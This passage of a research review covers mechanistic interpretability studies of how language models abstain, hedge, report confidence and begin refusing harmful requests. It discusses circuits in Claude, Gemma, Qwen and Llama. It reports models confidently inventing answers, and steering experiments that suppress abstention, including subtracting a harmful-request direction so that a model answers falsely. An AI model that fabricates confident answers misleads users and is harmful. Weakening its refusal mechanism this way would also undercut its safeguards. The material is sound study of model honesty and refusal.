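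which removes the part of each row that lies along d. After they did this to every such matrix, no component could write in that direction, and abstention fell sharply. Gemma's ordinary abstention therefore depends on a signal for unfamiliar names that promotes it. The evidence that recognition suppresses abstention is weaker, since it rests on the small effect of the known-entity direction. Both effects were less pronounced in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

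### Less attention to unfamiliar names

The unknown-entity feature also interferes with factual recall. When Gemma answers a question about a known entity, early heads gather the parts of the name at its last token. Later heads, called attribute-extraction heads, attend from the end of the prompt to that token and copy the relevant facts. Two of these heads in Gemma 2 2B, L18H5 and L20H3, attend more to known names than to unknown ones.

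Ferrando and colleagues found that steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention, even for known names, while steering with the known-entity feature increased it. The reduction is a case of attention inhibition, as in GPT-2's name task. The effect of steering was subtler in Gemma 2 9B.

They didn't test whether the loss of attention contributes to abstention. The unknown-entity feature could promote abstention directly, or the model could abstain because no strong candidate answer reaches the output. Adding the feature while holding the attention patterns at their original values would be a way to separate the two.

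### Abstention as the default in Claude

Lindsey and colleagues traced a more complete circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Without chat formatting, the model completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asks which sport he plays, the model apologises and says it can't find a definitive record of him.

The attribution graph for the first word of the apology contains two competing pathways. Features related to sport promote the name of a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. The "can't answer" features are active when Claude questions the premise of a request or says that it lacks information. They receive direct input from features that are active in almost any exchange between a user and the assistant, which suggests that they are on by default. Features for unfamiliar names activate them further. These unfamiliar-name features also seem to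 be on by default whenever a name appears, because the tokens of the name and a general feature for first names are enough to activate them.

When the prompt is about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are weaker or inactive. Features specific to Jordan activate features that represent a known entity or a known answer, and these inhibit the "can't answer" features. Lindsey and colleagues found this inhibition because they already knew from the Batkin prompt which features to examine.

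The researchers tested the connection by intervening in the model. Activating the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt made Claude name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Inhibiting them in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball". On this account, Claude can answer even an easy question only if the known-answer features suppress the features that make it admit ignorance.

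### A toy gate

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Let k measure how strongly the model recognises a name, from 0 for not at all to 1 for fully. Suppose the combined activity of the "can't answer" features is

activity = max(0, 1.5 − 2k),

and the model abstains when this is above 0.5. The 1.5 is the default input from the chat format and 2k is the inhibition from recognition.

| Recognition (k) | Activity | Response |
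|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | Abstains |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | Answers without knowing |
| 1 | 0 | Answers |

The first row corresponds to Batkin and the last to Jordan. In the middle row, the name is familiar enough to bring the activity below 0.5, but the model doesn't have the fact the user wants. The gate can't detect this because its formula includes no term for whether the model has that fact.

### Recognition without knowledge

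Lindsey and colleagues found a real case that matches the middle row. When they asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is famous and in Karpathy's field, but he didn't co-write it. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's researchers, Claude said it couldn't confidently name a paper.

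None of the known-answer features were active for Batson. When the researchers activated them, this inhibited the "can't answer" features and made Claude invent a paper. Stronger activation had a stronger effect. For Karpathy, several of the known-entity and known-answer features were active, though less than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers inhibited them substantially, the "can't answer" features became more active and Claude eventually abstained. In the toy gate, cutting k from 0.6 to 0.3 raises the activity from 0.3 to 0.9, with the same result.

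Recognising Karpathy's name therefore blocked an admission of ignorance that would have been appropriate. Once Claude had started to answer, a famous paper on deep learning was a reasonable guess, so the circuit explains why Claude answered at all better than it explains why Claude named that particular paper.

Models can recognise many names they know little about. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on the names of 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Linear probes on the models' activations separated the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly at every size. Knowledge of the athletes improved much more with size. When all five sampled answers about an athlete had to be entirely correct, the models, from smallest to largest, passed for 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous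 athletes. A more lenient standard that ignored harmless omissions and cut-off answers gave 6, 16, 24 and 33. The smallest model recognised nearly all the famous names but could reliably describe few of the athletes by either standard, so a gate that allowed an answer whenever the model recognised a name would let most of its errors through.

The Bielik models don't seem to have an effective gate. Across 2,520 answers, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented athletes, Brzezinka found two abstentions and one hedged answer. So a model can contain a clear signal that a name is unfamiliar without using it to abstain.

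Some models also contain a signal more closely tied to whether the answer will be right. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, which predates Gemma 2, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature whose activity just before the answer differed between questions the model then answered correctly and those it got wrong. Given one question of each kind, the feature's activity would correctly distinguish them about 73% of the time. In ordinary text, the feature is active on phrases about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a statement that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. The model attempted every question in this comparison, so the signal was not enough to make it abstain.

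### What the Claude circuit leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues report that activating the "unknown name" features in the Michael Jordan prompt unexpectedly failed to make Claude abstain, although the graph shows those features promoting abstention. One possible reason is that the features supply too little input while recognition of Jordan is still inhibiting the gate. In the toy gate with k at 1, the sum before the cut-off at zero is −0.5, so additional input has to exceed 1.0 before the model abstains.

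Even if that explanation is right, a broader problem remains, because most of the interventions had an interesting effect only at strengths that were high compared with the features' normal activity. If the known-answer features were the main control on abstention, modest changes to them should affect it, at least for names near the threshold. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had captured only part of the mechanism. The rest could lie in features the transcoder failed to learn, or in attention, which their graphs hold fixed.

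Inputs other than recognition also affect the gate. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives a preliminary example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku is told to act as a preschool student. Asked for the square root of 27, it responds that it doesn't know and suggests playing with blocks. Without the instruction, or when told to act as a graduate student, it correctly answers 3√3. In the attribution graph, features for role-playing as a child increase the activity of "I don't know" features.

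A feature for hard problems adds to this effect. It is also active when the model plays a graduate student, so it can't cause abstention on its own. It is inactive for the square root of 25, which the preschool character answers, and increasing its activation on that problem makes abstention more likely. These influences would change the 1.5 that the toy gate's formula treats as fixed. The evidence comes from one graph, so we don't know how often a persona has this effect.

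### A model that attempts an answer first

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, argues that Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B instead attempts an answer by default, and that abstention is an additional state that particular questions trigger.

The study uses 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. They cover well-known facts from before the model's training cutoff, obscure facts from the same period, and later events. Most studies compare only easy old questions with new ones, so it is hard to separate a model's ignorance from the date in the question. Obscure older questions, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards, make it possible to separate the two.

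| Questions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known (143) | 89 | 54 | 0 |
| Obscure (153) | 51 | 102 | 0 |
| After the training data ended (488) | 95 | 246 | 147 |

Qwen abstained 147 times, always on a question about later events. It never abstained on the older questions, though it got 156 of them wrong. Nearly all the later questions name a year, and 330 of them come from files prepared to elicit abstention. Almost all the abstentions begin with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Qwen therefore seems to abstain in response to a recent date rather than whenever it doesn't know the answer.

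Kazei then looked for a direction in the residual stream that separates upcoming abstentions from upcoming wrong answers, and added it once, just before the first word of the response. At 0.9 times the length of the residual stream vector, this made 97% of the responses that had been wrong open with the usual abstention wording. But only 30% became real abstentions, because the rest went on to give an answer. Subtracting the direction at 1.2 times the vector's length turned 77% of abstentions into wrong answers and left 93% of correct answers correct. Suppressing abstention didn't reveal hidden knowledge, which suggests that the direction controls how the response opens and has little to do with whether the model knows the fact.

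Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing its internal state, also produced abstention in about a third of cases. Pushing along a single autoencoder feature whose main effect is to promote the word "as" produced abstention at a similar rate. Each test used only 30 questions, so the rates could still differ moderately, but the result suggests that the push works by changing the first word. Something else must help sustain a natural abstention, since the model still answered in most cases where it was forced to begin with those words.

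The direction probably acts close to the output, so it reveals little about the earlier computation that chooses between answering and abstaining. Another argument in the paper has the same limitation. Kazei searched 32,768 features, found some that mark abstention but none that mark made-up answers, and concluded that making something up is the default. But the Claude circuit would produce the same pattern, because once recognition inhibits the "can't answer" features, the model can make up an answer without a separate feature for doing so.

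The lack of abstentions on obscure questions isn't decisive either. A question about the Academy Awards contains a name that almost any model recognises, so a gate like Claude's could open for it and produce the same wrong answer. Better evidence comes from PopQA, a set of questions about entities that range from famous to little known. Qwen3-1.7B abstained on 1.7% of these questions, while Llama 3.2 3B abstained on 62.9%. Of the questions about later events that each model failed to answer correctly, Llama abstained on 97.5% and Qwen on 37%.

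Kazei groups Llama with Claude and Gemma 2 as models that abstain by default. Llama's behaviour fits this grouping, but the study did not trace the inhibition. The grouping is doubtful for Gemma because Ferrando and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B answered many questions about unknown entities, and in Kazei's data Gemma falls between Qwen and Llama.

Not all Qwen models need a recent date to abstain. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) tested Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode on questions with real names and on otherwise identical questions with fictional ones. When asked who played a nonexistent film character, the model wrote in its reasoning that it didn't recall the name, then gave an uncertain answer. They computed a direction from the difference between the two sets of questions. Adding it in the middle layers increased abstention, and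 subtracting it decreased abstention. Qwen3-4B is larger than Kazei's model and reasons before answering. Either could explain why the results differ, though steering had nearly the same effects with reasoning turned off.

Their direction for harmful requests also affected abstention. When they subtracted it, the model confidently named an actress for the nonexistent character. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also reports that abstention and the refusal of harmful requests share much of their internal direction.

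### Whether post-training sets the default

Pretraining does little to teach a base model to abstain, because internet text that starts to say what sport someone plays usually goes on to name it. With the same weights, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes such sentences when researchers remove the chat formatting and abstains when they restore it. Post-training appears to have connected features for the chat format to the "can't answer" features, so that the format activates them by default.

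Recognition seems to develop before post-training. Ferrando and colleagues found their features with autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2, and the same directions also controlled abstention in the chat version. They concluded that post-training had reused an existing mechanism.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) report that post-training also adds features. They used a crosscoder to compare the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for both models but gives each feature a separate decoder for each model. If a feature's decoder for the base model is near zero, post-training may have introduced the feature. The usual training method wrongly marked many shared features as new, so they used a different one that largely avoided the problem. The chat-specific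 features they found include ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of request that lead to refusal. The two results are compatible if the base model already recognises names and post-training adds features that turn this recognition into a response.

Differences in training might explain why Llama abstains so much more than Qwen. Llama 3's developers found questions that the model answered confidently but wrongly, and trained it to abstain on them. Kazei says that the report on Qwen3 describes nothing comparable. Gemma 2's technical report, as quoted by Ferrando and colleagues, says that training data encouraging refusals "to minimize hallucinations" improved factuality, so Kazei's similar claim about Gemma is too strong for Gemma 2. Training a model to abstain doesn't necessarily make abstention a strong default.

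These families also differ in their pretraining data and architecture, so the cleanest test would start from one base model and change only the post-training. Son and colleagues came close when they trained the same three chat models on abstention and on refusing harmful requests, in both orders. Training on abstention first preserved the models' ability to answer factual questions, while the reverse order reduced it substantially. They suggest that the reverse order broadly suppressed responding. If so, the order of training can change how readily a model answers. But the lower scores could also mean that the models forgot something, and the researchers didn't trace the circuits the two orders produced.

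### Circuits in newer models

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the components behind abstention in ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3. Their unanswerable questions include some with no definite answer and others that come with a passage from which the necessary information is missing. Before the model produced its first word, they measured

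margin = highest logit of a token that starts an answer − highest logit of a token that starts an abstention.

A margin of zero or more predicts that the model will answer, and predictions based on the margin's sign matched the full response 97.6% of the time. On average across models, 27% of unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or more, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

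Because logits are sums, the researchers could follow each layer's contribution to the margin. On unanswerable questions, the contributions favoured answering through about the first 80% of the network, whether or not the model eventually abstained. After that, the margin fell sharply when the model abstained, but when the model answered, the margin kept rising until about 90% of the way through and then fell too late to change the outcome.

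This looks more like Kazei's account, in which an attempt to answer builds up first and abstention is added later. But features like Claude's "can't answer" group could be active much earlier and affect the output only through late layers, so the timing of these direct contributions doesn't show which response is the default.

To identify individual components, Nguyen and colleagues gave each attention head and MLP layer an adjustable gate and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They repeated the training with added pressure to open every gate and, separately, to close every gate. They called a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open despite pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed despite pressure to open. A median of 5.2% of components met either criterion.

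The labels are easy to misread because a component labelled commitment-promoting can push toward abstention. Training rewards the difference between a component's effects on answerable and unanswerable questions. Suppose a component changes the margin by −1 on answerable questions and by −3 on unanswerable ones (invented numbers). It pushes toward abstention on both, but training keeps its gate open because it pushes harder where abstention is right, so the method would label it commitment-promoting. This may explain a result that Nguyen and colleagues call counterintuitive. When they removed the commitment-promoting components, responses changed from abstaining to answering at a rate of 31.7%, and from answering to abstaining at only 3.4%.

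Amplifying the components had effects closer to what their names suggest. Multiplying the output of the commitment-promoting group by up to 3 reduced abstention on answerable questions from 32.0% to 21.0% but increased answers to unanswerable ones from 29.6% to 41.8%. Amplifying the other group had roughly the opposite effect. At factors of 10 or more, amplifying the first group nearly eliminated mistaken abstentions, while amplifying the second still left many unanswerable questions answered, even at a factor of 1,000. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the signal for abstention is too weak to guarantee it. But at such extreme factors, the amplified output overwhelms the rest of the residual stream, so the results at moderate factors are a better guide to normal operation.

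A small classifier given each component's contribution separately was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the sign of the margin at choosing between answering and abstaining, and it reduced mistaken abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. Some of the gain could come from a better cut-off than zero, but the classifier also ranked the questions more accurately by whether they had an answer. Adding the contributions into a single margin therefore loses information about what the model can answer.

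## Hedging and stated confidence

A chat model that answers a question instead of abstaining can still express doubt by hedging, or by giving a low score when a user asks how confident it is. Anyone with access to its token probabilities can also estimate its confidence from those. These measures often differ, and an intervention that changes one can leave another almost unchanged.

### One answer, several levels of confidence

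*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes the example of a user asking for the 29th largest city in England. Suppose a model replies "Bournemouth" without a hedge and, when asked, says that it is 95% confident. But just before answering, it gave "Bournemouth" a probability of 0.4 and two other cities 0.3 each. (The confidence score and probabilities are invented.) The model's wording and score express near certainty about an answer that its token probabilities suggest is a guess.

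Token probabilities also depend on how the model phrases its answer. Ji and colleagues therefore use semantic entropy, which does not depend on phrasing. They sample several answers to the same question, group those that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy of the groups. If four of ten answers are Bournemouth and two other cities get three each, the entropy is 1.57 bits. If all ten are Bournemouth, it is zero, even if Bournemouth is wrong.

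A useful confidence signal should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Hedging does poorly by this measure. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, for an AUROC of 0.56.

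Stated confidence scores do little better. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested four models on multiple-choice questions without extended reasoning. Token probabilities had an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated scores out of 100 and 0.53 to 0.65 for a scale of verbal labels.

A model might still use hedges consistently in its own way, with "perhaps" always marking the same level of doubt. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They estimated a model's confidence in each sentence from how often its other sampled answers contradicted that sentence, then averaged these estimates for each hedging phrase. The averages for different phrases were close together. For most models,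 the ranking of phrases by average confidence was fairly consistent across tasks, but for many of them this depended on including sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Whether a model hedges is therefore a much better indicator of its confidence than which hedge it uses.

### A direction for verbal uncertainty

Ji and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that controls how much doubt a model expresses. They asked three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters short factual questions, using a prompt that encouraged them to express uncertainty. A larger model then scored the doubt in each answer. The researchers took the questions with the highest and lowest scores and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each question, before the model had begun to answer. The direction is

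r = average state before uncertain answers − average state before certain answers,

scaled to length 1. Adding it during a run made the models' answers more doubtful, and subtracting it made them more assertive. A direction computed from one set of questions also worked on the other two sets. Answers such as "I don't know" count as highly uncertain, however, so the direction may combine hedging with abstention.

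The doubt a model expressed was only loosely related to its semantic entropy. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.59 on one dataset, 0.38 on another and 0.05 on PopQA. The PopQA figure probably exaggerates the mismatch, because Llama abstained on 42.8% of those questions. A model that says "I don't know" in every sample expresses great doubt but has low semantic entropy, since the samples all mean the same thing.

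To reduce confident errors, Ji and colleagues added the direction only to responses that a detector had flagged as likely to be wrong. The strength of the push was

α = semantic uncertainty − verbal uncertainty,

with both rescaled to a common range and α kept between zero and a maximum. An answer with a semantic uncertainty of 0.8 and a verbal uncertainty of 0.2 would get a push of 0.6, while one that already expressed enough doubt would get none. The table gives averages over the three datasets, as percentages of all questions.

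| Model | Confident and wrong | Wrong, hedged or not | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 32.4 → 25.7 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 46.9 → 35.4 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 48.1 → 43.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 29.7 → 27.0 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

Confident errors fell by about 30% on average, but much of the improvement came from abstention. In Llama 3.1 8B, confident errors fell by 10.1 percentage points. Total wrong answers fell by 6.7 points, so hedging on wrong answers accounted for only the other 3.4 points. In Qwen2.5 7B, by contrast, most of the improvement came from hedging.

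Some of the effect isn't specific to the direction. On TriviaQA, random vectors of comparable strength reduced Llama's rate of confident errors from 23.3% to 20.1%, while the real direction reduced it to 19.0%. The gap between the two was larger on the other two datasets. On NQ-Open, random vectors reduced the rate from 40.2% to 35.2%, while the real direction reduced it to 26.2%.

### Certainty as the default in Qwen3-4B

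*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) studied what determines whether Qwen3-4B hedges, using puzzles that supply all the relevant information. For example, if a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one, the right answer to "Is it in the blue box?" is that it might be. If the puzzle also rules out the red box, the pencil must be in the blue one.

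The test set contained 300 puzzles with an undetermined answer and 150 with a determined one, each presented in three formats. In the verbal format, the model completed a sentence that began "The pencil", so it had to choose between words such as "is" and "might". In the abstention format, the model had instructions to say "I don't know" if the information was insufficient. In the numeric format, it gave a confidence score from 1 to 5, and any score below 5 counted as uncertain.

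Qwen consistently answered with certainty when the answer was determined. The table shows how often it also did so when the answer was undetermined, and how many of those errors the researchers corrected by boosting 20 features.

| Format | Certain when it shouldn't be | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging words | 14% | 32 of 34 |
| Abstention | 27% | 30 of 82 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 80% | 1 of 241 |

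The 14% excludes 61 responses in which the model listed the possible boxes or repeated the clues. The paper's appendix also reports 33 errors in this format, not 34.

Mazzaccara and colleagues examined a transcoder's features in layers 20 to 29 on puzzles that Qwen had answered correctly. They ranked the features by how much their activity differed between the two types of puzzle and by how strongly they pushed the output toward "is" and "did" or toward "might" and "could". Shared features produced most of the activity on both types. When the answer was undetermined, a small group of uncertainty features supplied most of the push toward hedging words, and 15 of them accounted for half of the direct push. Features specific to certainty contributed almost nothing to the choice of "is". The researchers concluded that the model is certain by default, through many shared features, and that it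 needs a few dedicated features to override this default and hedge.

They tested this by scaling down the top 20 uncertainty features on puzzles where Qwen had hedged correctly. The share of correct responses fell from 99% to 69% when they reduced the features to three-quarters of their normal activation, to 39% at half, to 16% at a quarter, and to 0% when they removed the features entirely. Removing the top 20 certainty features on determined puzzles had no effect, and neither did removing random features on either type of puzzle.

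Part of the fall to zero is unsurprising, because the researchers had selected features that promote hedging words. The difference between the two removals is better evidence, since they chose the certainty features in the same way. But "is" is very common after "The pencil" in any text, so the default may partly reflect grammar as well as confidence.

The errors are consistent with an override that is sometimes too weak. When Qwen wrongly chose "is", only 43.5% of the uncertainty features were active, and those were at about two-thirds of their usual strength. Multiplying the top 20 by 1.5 corrected 23 of the 34 errors, and multiplying them by 2.5 corrected 32. But the certainty features accounted for 18.5% of feature activity in these errors, compared with 5.3% when Qwen hedged correctly. Mazzaccara and colleagues removed those features only where certainty was appropriate, so it isn't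 clear whether removing them in the error cases would have restored hedging.

The uncertainty features do more than produce particular English words. The researchers identified them using only "might" and "could", but tripling their activation corrected over a third of the failures to abstain. It also raised accuracy on undetermined puzzles from 43.9% to 57.2% in Italian and from 64.1% to 70.6% in Chinese.

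### Why the scores barely moved

Mazzaccara and colleagues attribute the failure on numeric scores to saturation, since the model gave "5" an average probability of 0.95 in these errors. Saturation seems insufficient to explain the failure. In the verbal format, boosting the features raised the probability of hedging from 0.11 to 0.95, a shift of about 5 logits, while a shift of only about 3 logits would reduce a probability of 0.95 to 0.5. The comparison is rough because an average can hide more extreme cases, but it suggests that the boost influenced the scores much less than the words.

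One reason could be that boosting multiplies a feature's existing activation, so a feature that is inactive in the numeric format stays inactive. Setting the features to the values they have when Qwen hedges would better test whether they can affect scores.

The numeric prompt is also ambiguous. Qwen had to score its confidence about the answer to a yes/no question, and a high score could reasonably mean certainty that the clues leave the answer open. It also had to give the score before giving any answer, so a mechanism like the one reported in the larger model Gemma 3 27B would have had no answer to evaluate. Gemma seems to evaluate an answer as soon as it has one. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* traces Gemma's stated confidence to the token just after the answer, where information about confidence appears in layers 21 to 25. Later layers carry that information to the position where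 the model states its confidence. When the researchers replaced the state after one answer with the state after another, the stated confidence moved toward that of the other answer.

### Components that inflate the score

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the components that produce high scores after wrong answers. They studied Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which first answered a factual question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. Because many different numbers can express high confidence, the researchers compared two groups of scores:

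D = average logit of 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99 − average logit of 0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

They read the logits of each number's first token just before the model stated its score. A higher D means a stronger preference for a high score.

They replaced each wrong answer in the conversation with the true one and asked for the model's confidence again. The replacement raised D in some cases and lowered it in others. To find the components that inflate confidence, they kept only the cases in which the true answer sharply lowered D, then estimated how much each connection in the model contributed to the change. In Qwen, the largest contributions came from MLP layers in the last third of the network, especially layers 30, 35 and 26. In Llama, attention head L14H3 had the largest effect, followed by MLP layer 27 and head L13H18. The components were much the same for all three sets of questions.

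In Qwen, the strongest 3,000 of about 528,000 connections alone reproduced most of the difference in D. Removing them eliminated 79% of D on PopQA. Ablating the ten main components together lowered D by 8.5, while the effects of ablating each one separately added up to 20.3. In GPT-2, by contrast, removing both the name movers and the backup heads did more damage than the sum of their separate effects. The Qwen components probably work partly in sequence, so ablating any one of them disrupts much of the same signal.

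In the replacement experiment, Qwen's confidence was higher for the answer it had given than for a replacement, whether or not the replacement was true. D fell by 8.50 when Zhao and colleagues substituted the true answer, and by 7.71 when, as a control, they substituted a different plausible but wrong answer. The main components were the same ten in both cases. The control rules out the interpretation that the models have more confidence in falsehoods than in truths.

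In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found that six chat models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn than when it appeared in the user's turn. The average gap was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the confidence measure. The turn label can't explain the fall in D, because Zhao and colleagues left their replacements in the assistant's turn. A simpler explanation is that the model assigned the replacement a lower probability than its own answer.

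Like any logit difference, D can't show whether a component promotes high scores or suppresses low ones.

### Whether the lower scores are more informative

Zhao and colleagues then subtracted an "overconfident" direction from the ten main components while the model stated its score. They applied the same correction to every question, including those the model had answered correctly. On PopQA, this reduced Qwen's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.492 to 0.111. The ECE of a larger, 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 0.647 to 0.068.

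A lower ECE doesn't mean that the model has become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. If it is right 17% of the time and always says that it is 17% confident, its ECE is zero, but its scores give no indication of which answers to trust. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), helps to separate calibration from discrimination. If all the answers in a bin have the same confidence,

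Brier = Σ (n(b)/N) · (confidence(b) − accuracy(b))² − Σ (n(b)/N) · (accuracy(b) − p)² + p(1 − p),

where p is the overall accuracy. The first sum measures miscalibration. The second measures discrimination, and it is zero when accuracy is the same at every level of confidence. Lower Brier scores are better.

| Model on PopQA | Steering strength | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 0.492 | 0.430 |
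| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |

At a strength of 0.8, Qwen's ECE and Brier score are both 0.170, exactly as they would be if the model were right 17% of the time and gave every answer a score of zero. If so, giving every answer a score of 17 would have produced a Brier score of 0.141, and the best steered result was only slightly better, at 0.130. Most of the improvement would then have come from lowering the scores on all answers.

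Llama's results show that calibration can improve while discrimination worsens. Increasing the strength from 0.5 to 0.6 reduced its ECE to 0.020 but worsened its Brier score. The model had already given its answers, so its accuracy hadn't changed. The higher strength almost certainly made its confidence scores less able to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Platt scaling, a standard statistical correction, fits one curve to a model's scores using questions with known answers, then adjusts every score by that curve. It can't improve discrimination, because it leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged, yet it reduced Llama's ECE on PopQA to 0.008. ECE can therefore fall without any improvement in discrimination. Zhao and colleagues' intervention is valuable mainly as evidence about which components set the general level of the scores. They didn't report AUROC, which would have measured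 discrimination directly.

To improve discrimination, a correction has to use information about the particular question. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) found such information in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, where a linear probe's output correlated at 0.80 with how often the model answered a question correctly. The probe's direction was almost perpendicular to the direction for stated confidence, so a model could change its stated confidence without changing its internal estimate of accuracy. The paper's correction reads this estimate for each question and steers the stated confidence toward it, which can lower confidence in a likely error and leave it high for a likely correct answer.

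### What a stated score predicts

If stated confidence only weakly predicts whether an answer is right, it may reflect something else. Kumaran tested whether it reflects a readiness to stand by the answer. After a model answered and rated its confidence, Kumaran used a separate prompt to ask whether to show the answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Kumaran did not tell the models about this choice before they gave their ratings.

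The ratings predicted whether the model would abstain better than they predicted whether its answer was correct. The median difference in AUROC was 0.13 for verbal labels and 0.20 for numbers, compared with 0.02 for token probabilities. A single signal of correctness could produce some of this difference if the model abstained whenever its rating fell below a cut-off. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted abstention but was close to chance at predicting correctness. The behavioural pattern also held in four reasoning models. In Gemma 4 31B, steering along a direction for stated confidence changed how often the model later abstained, so stated confidence and abstention share at least part of a mechanism in that model.

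That result fits the finding that Qwen3-4B's uncertainty features affect both hedging and abstention. It makes a general separation between numeric scores and other expressions of doubt a less likely explanation for the failure on scores. The separation may occur only in Qwen3-4B, or only when a prompt asks for a score before an answer.

### Override or inhibition

Qwen3-4B's hedging seems to come more from detecting uncertainty than from releasing a suppressed response. Its uncertainty features activate when the clues leave several possibilities open, and they directly promote hedging words. Removing these features eliminates hedging, as expected if they drive it. Removing the certainty features did not make the model hedge on puzzles whose clues determine the answer, as it might have if those features were suppressing hedging. This is almost the reverse of the default "can't answer" circuit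 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where recognising a name inhibits features that would otherwise produce abstention.

The evidence doesn't rule out inhibition. The uncertainty features could suppress "is" as well as promote "might". The broad set of shared features could also inhibit the uncertainty features, and removing 20 certainty features wouldn't reveal this. Mazzaccara and colleagues found a few shared features that suppress output words. One in layer 35 suppressed both assertive and hedging words, with a slightly stronger effect on hedging words, so it didn't simply favor one kind by suppressing the other.

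*Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) reports that suppressing features specific to uncertainty reduced accuracy, by up to 8.7% in a Gemma model, while suppressing features specific to wrong answers had no measurable effect. The uncertainty features may not be the ones that make Qwen hedge, but the result is a reason to check a model's answers as well as its expressed confidence after an ablation.

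Post-training may strengthen the confident default. On multiple-choice questions, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised ECE by an average of 13.1 percentage points and adding the chat format raised it by another 2.7. They didn't look for a circuit, so the increase could have other causes. Researchers have traced the override only in Qwen3-4B with reasoning mode off. Kumaran's results suggest that stated confidence behaves similarly in much larger models, but they don't show that those models hedge by the same mechanism.

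## How a harmful request is detected and turned into a refusal

A refusal seems to start with detection, as a hedge does in Qwen3-4B. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for particular dangers activate features for harmful requests in general, which then activate features that begin a refusal. Researchers have also found a signal that promotes refusal in many open models, but they disagree about how many directions carry it and how small a part of the model produces it.

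### From bleach and ammonia to "I"

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Claude refuses because mixing the two produces chloramine, a toxic gas. It will write an advertisement for either product alone, so the model has to infer the danger from the combination.

Claude's refusals usually begin with "I", as in "I apologize", so the researchers traced what promoted that word. In the attribution graph, features that represent the danger feed into general "harmful request" features. These feed into refusal features, which raise the logit of "I".

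The graph for a direct question about how to make a bomb shows more of the early steps. Features for "bomb" and "make" together activate features for making a bomb, which activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. The features for harmful requests and refusals also receive input from features for chat dialogue and for requests, so a mention of a bomb in a history book would supply only part of the input that activates them.

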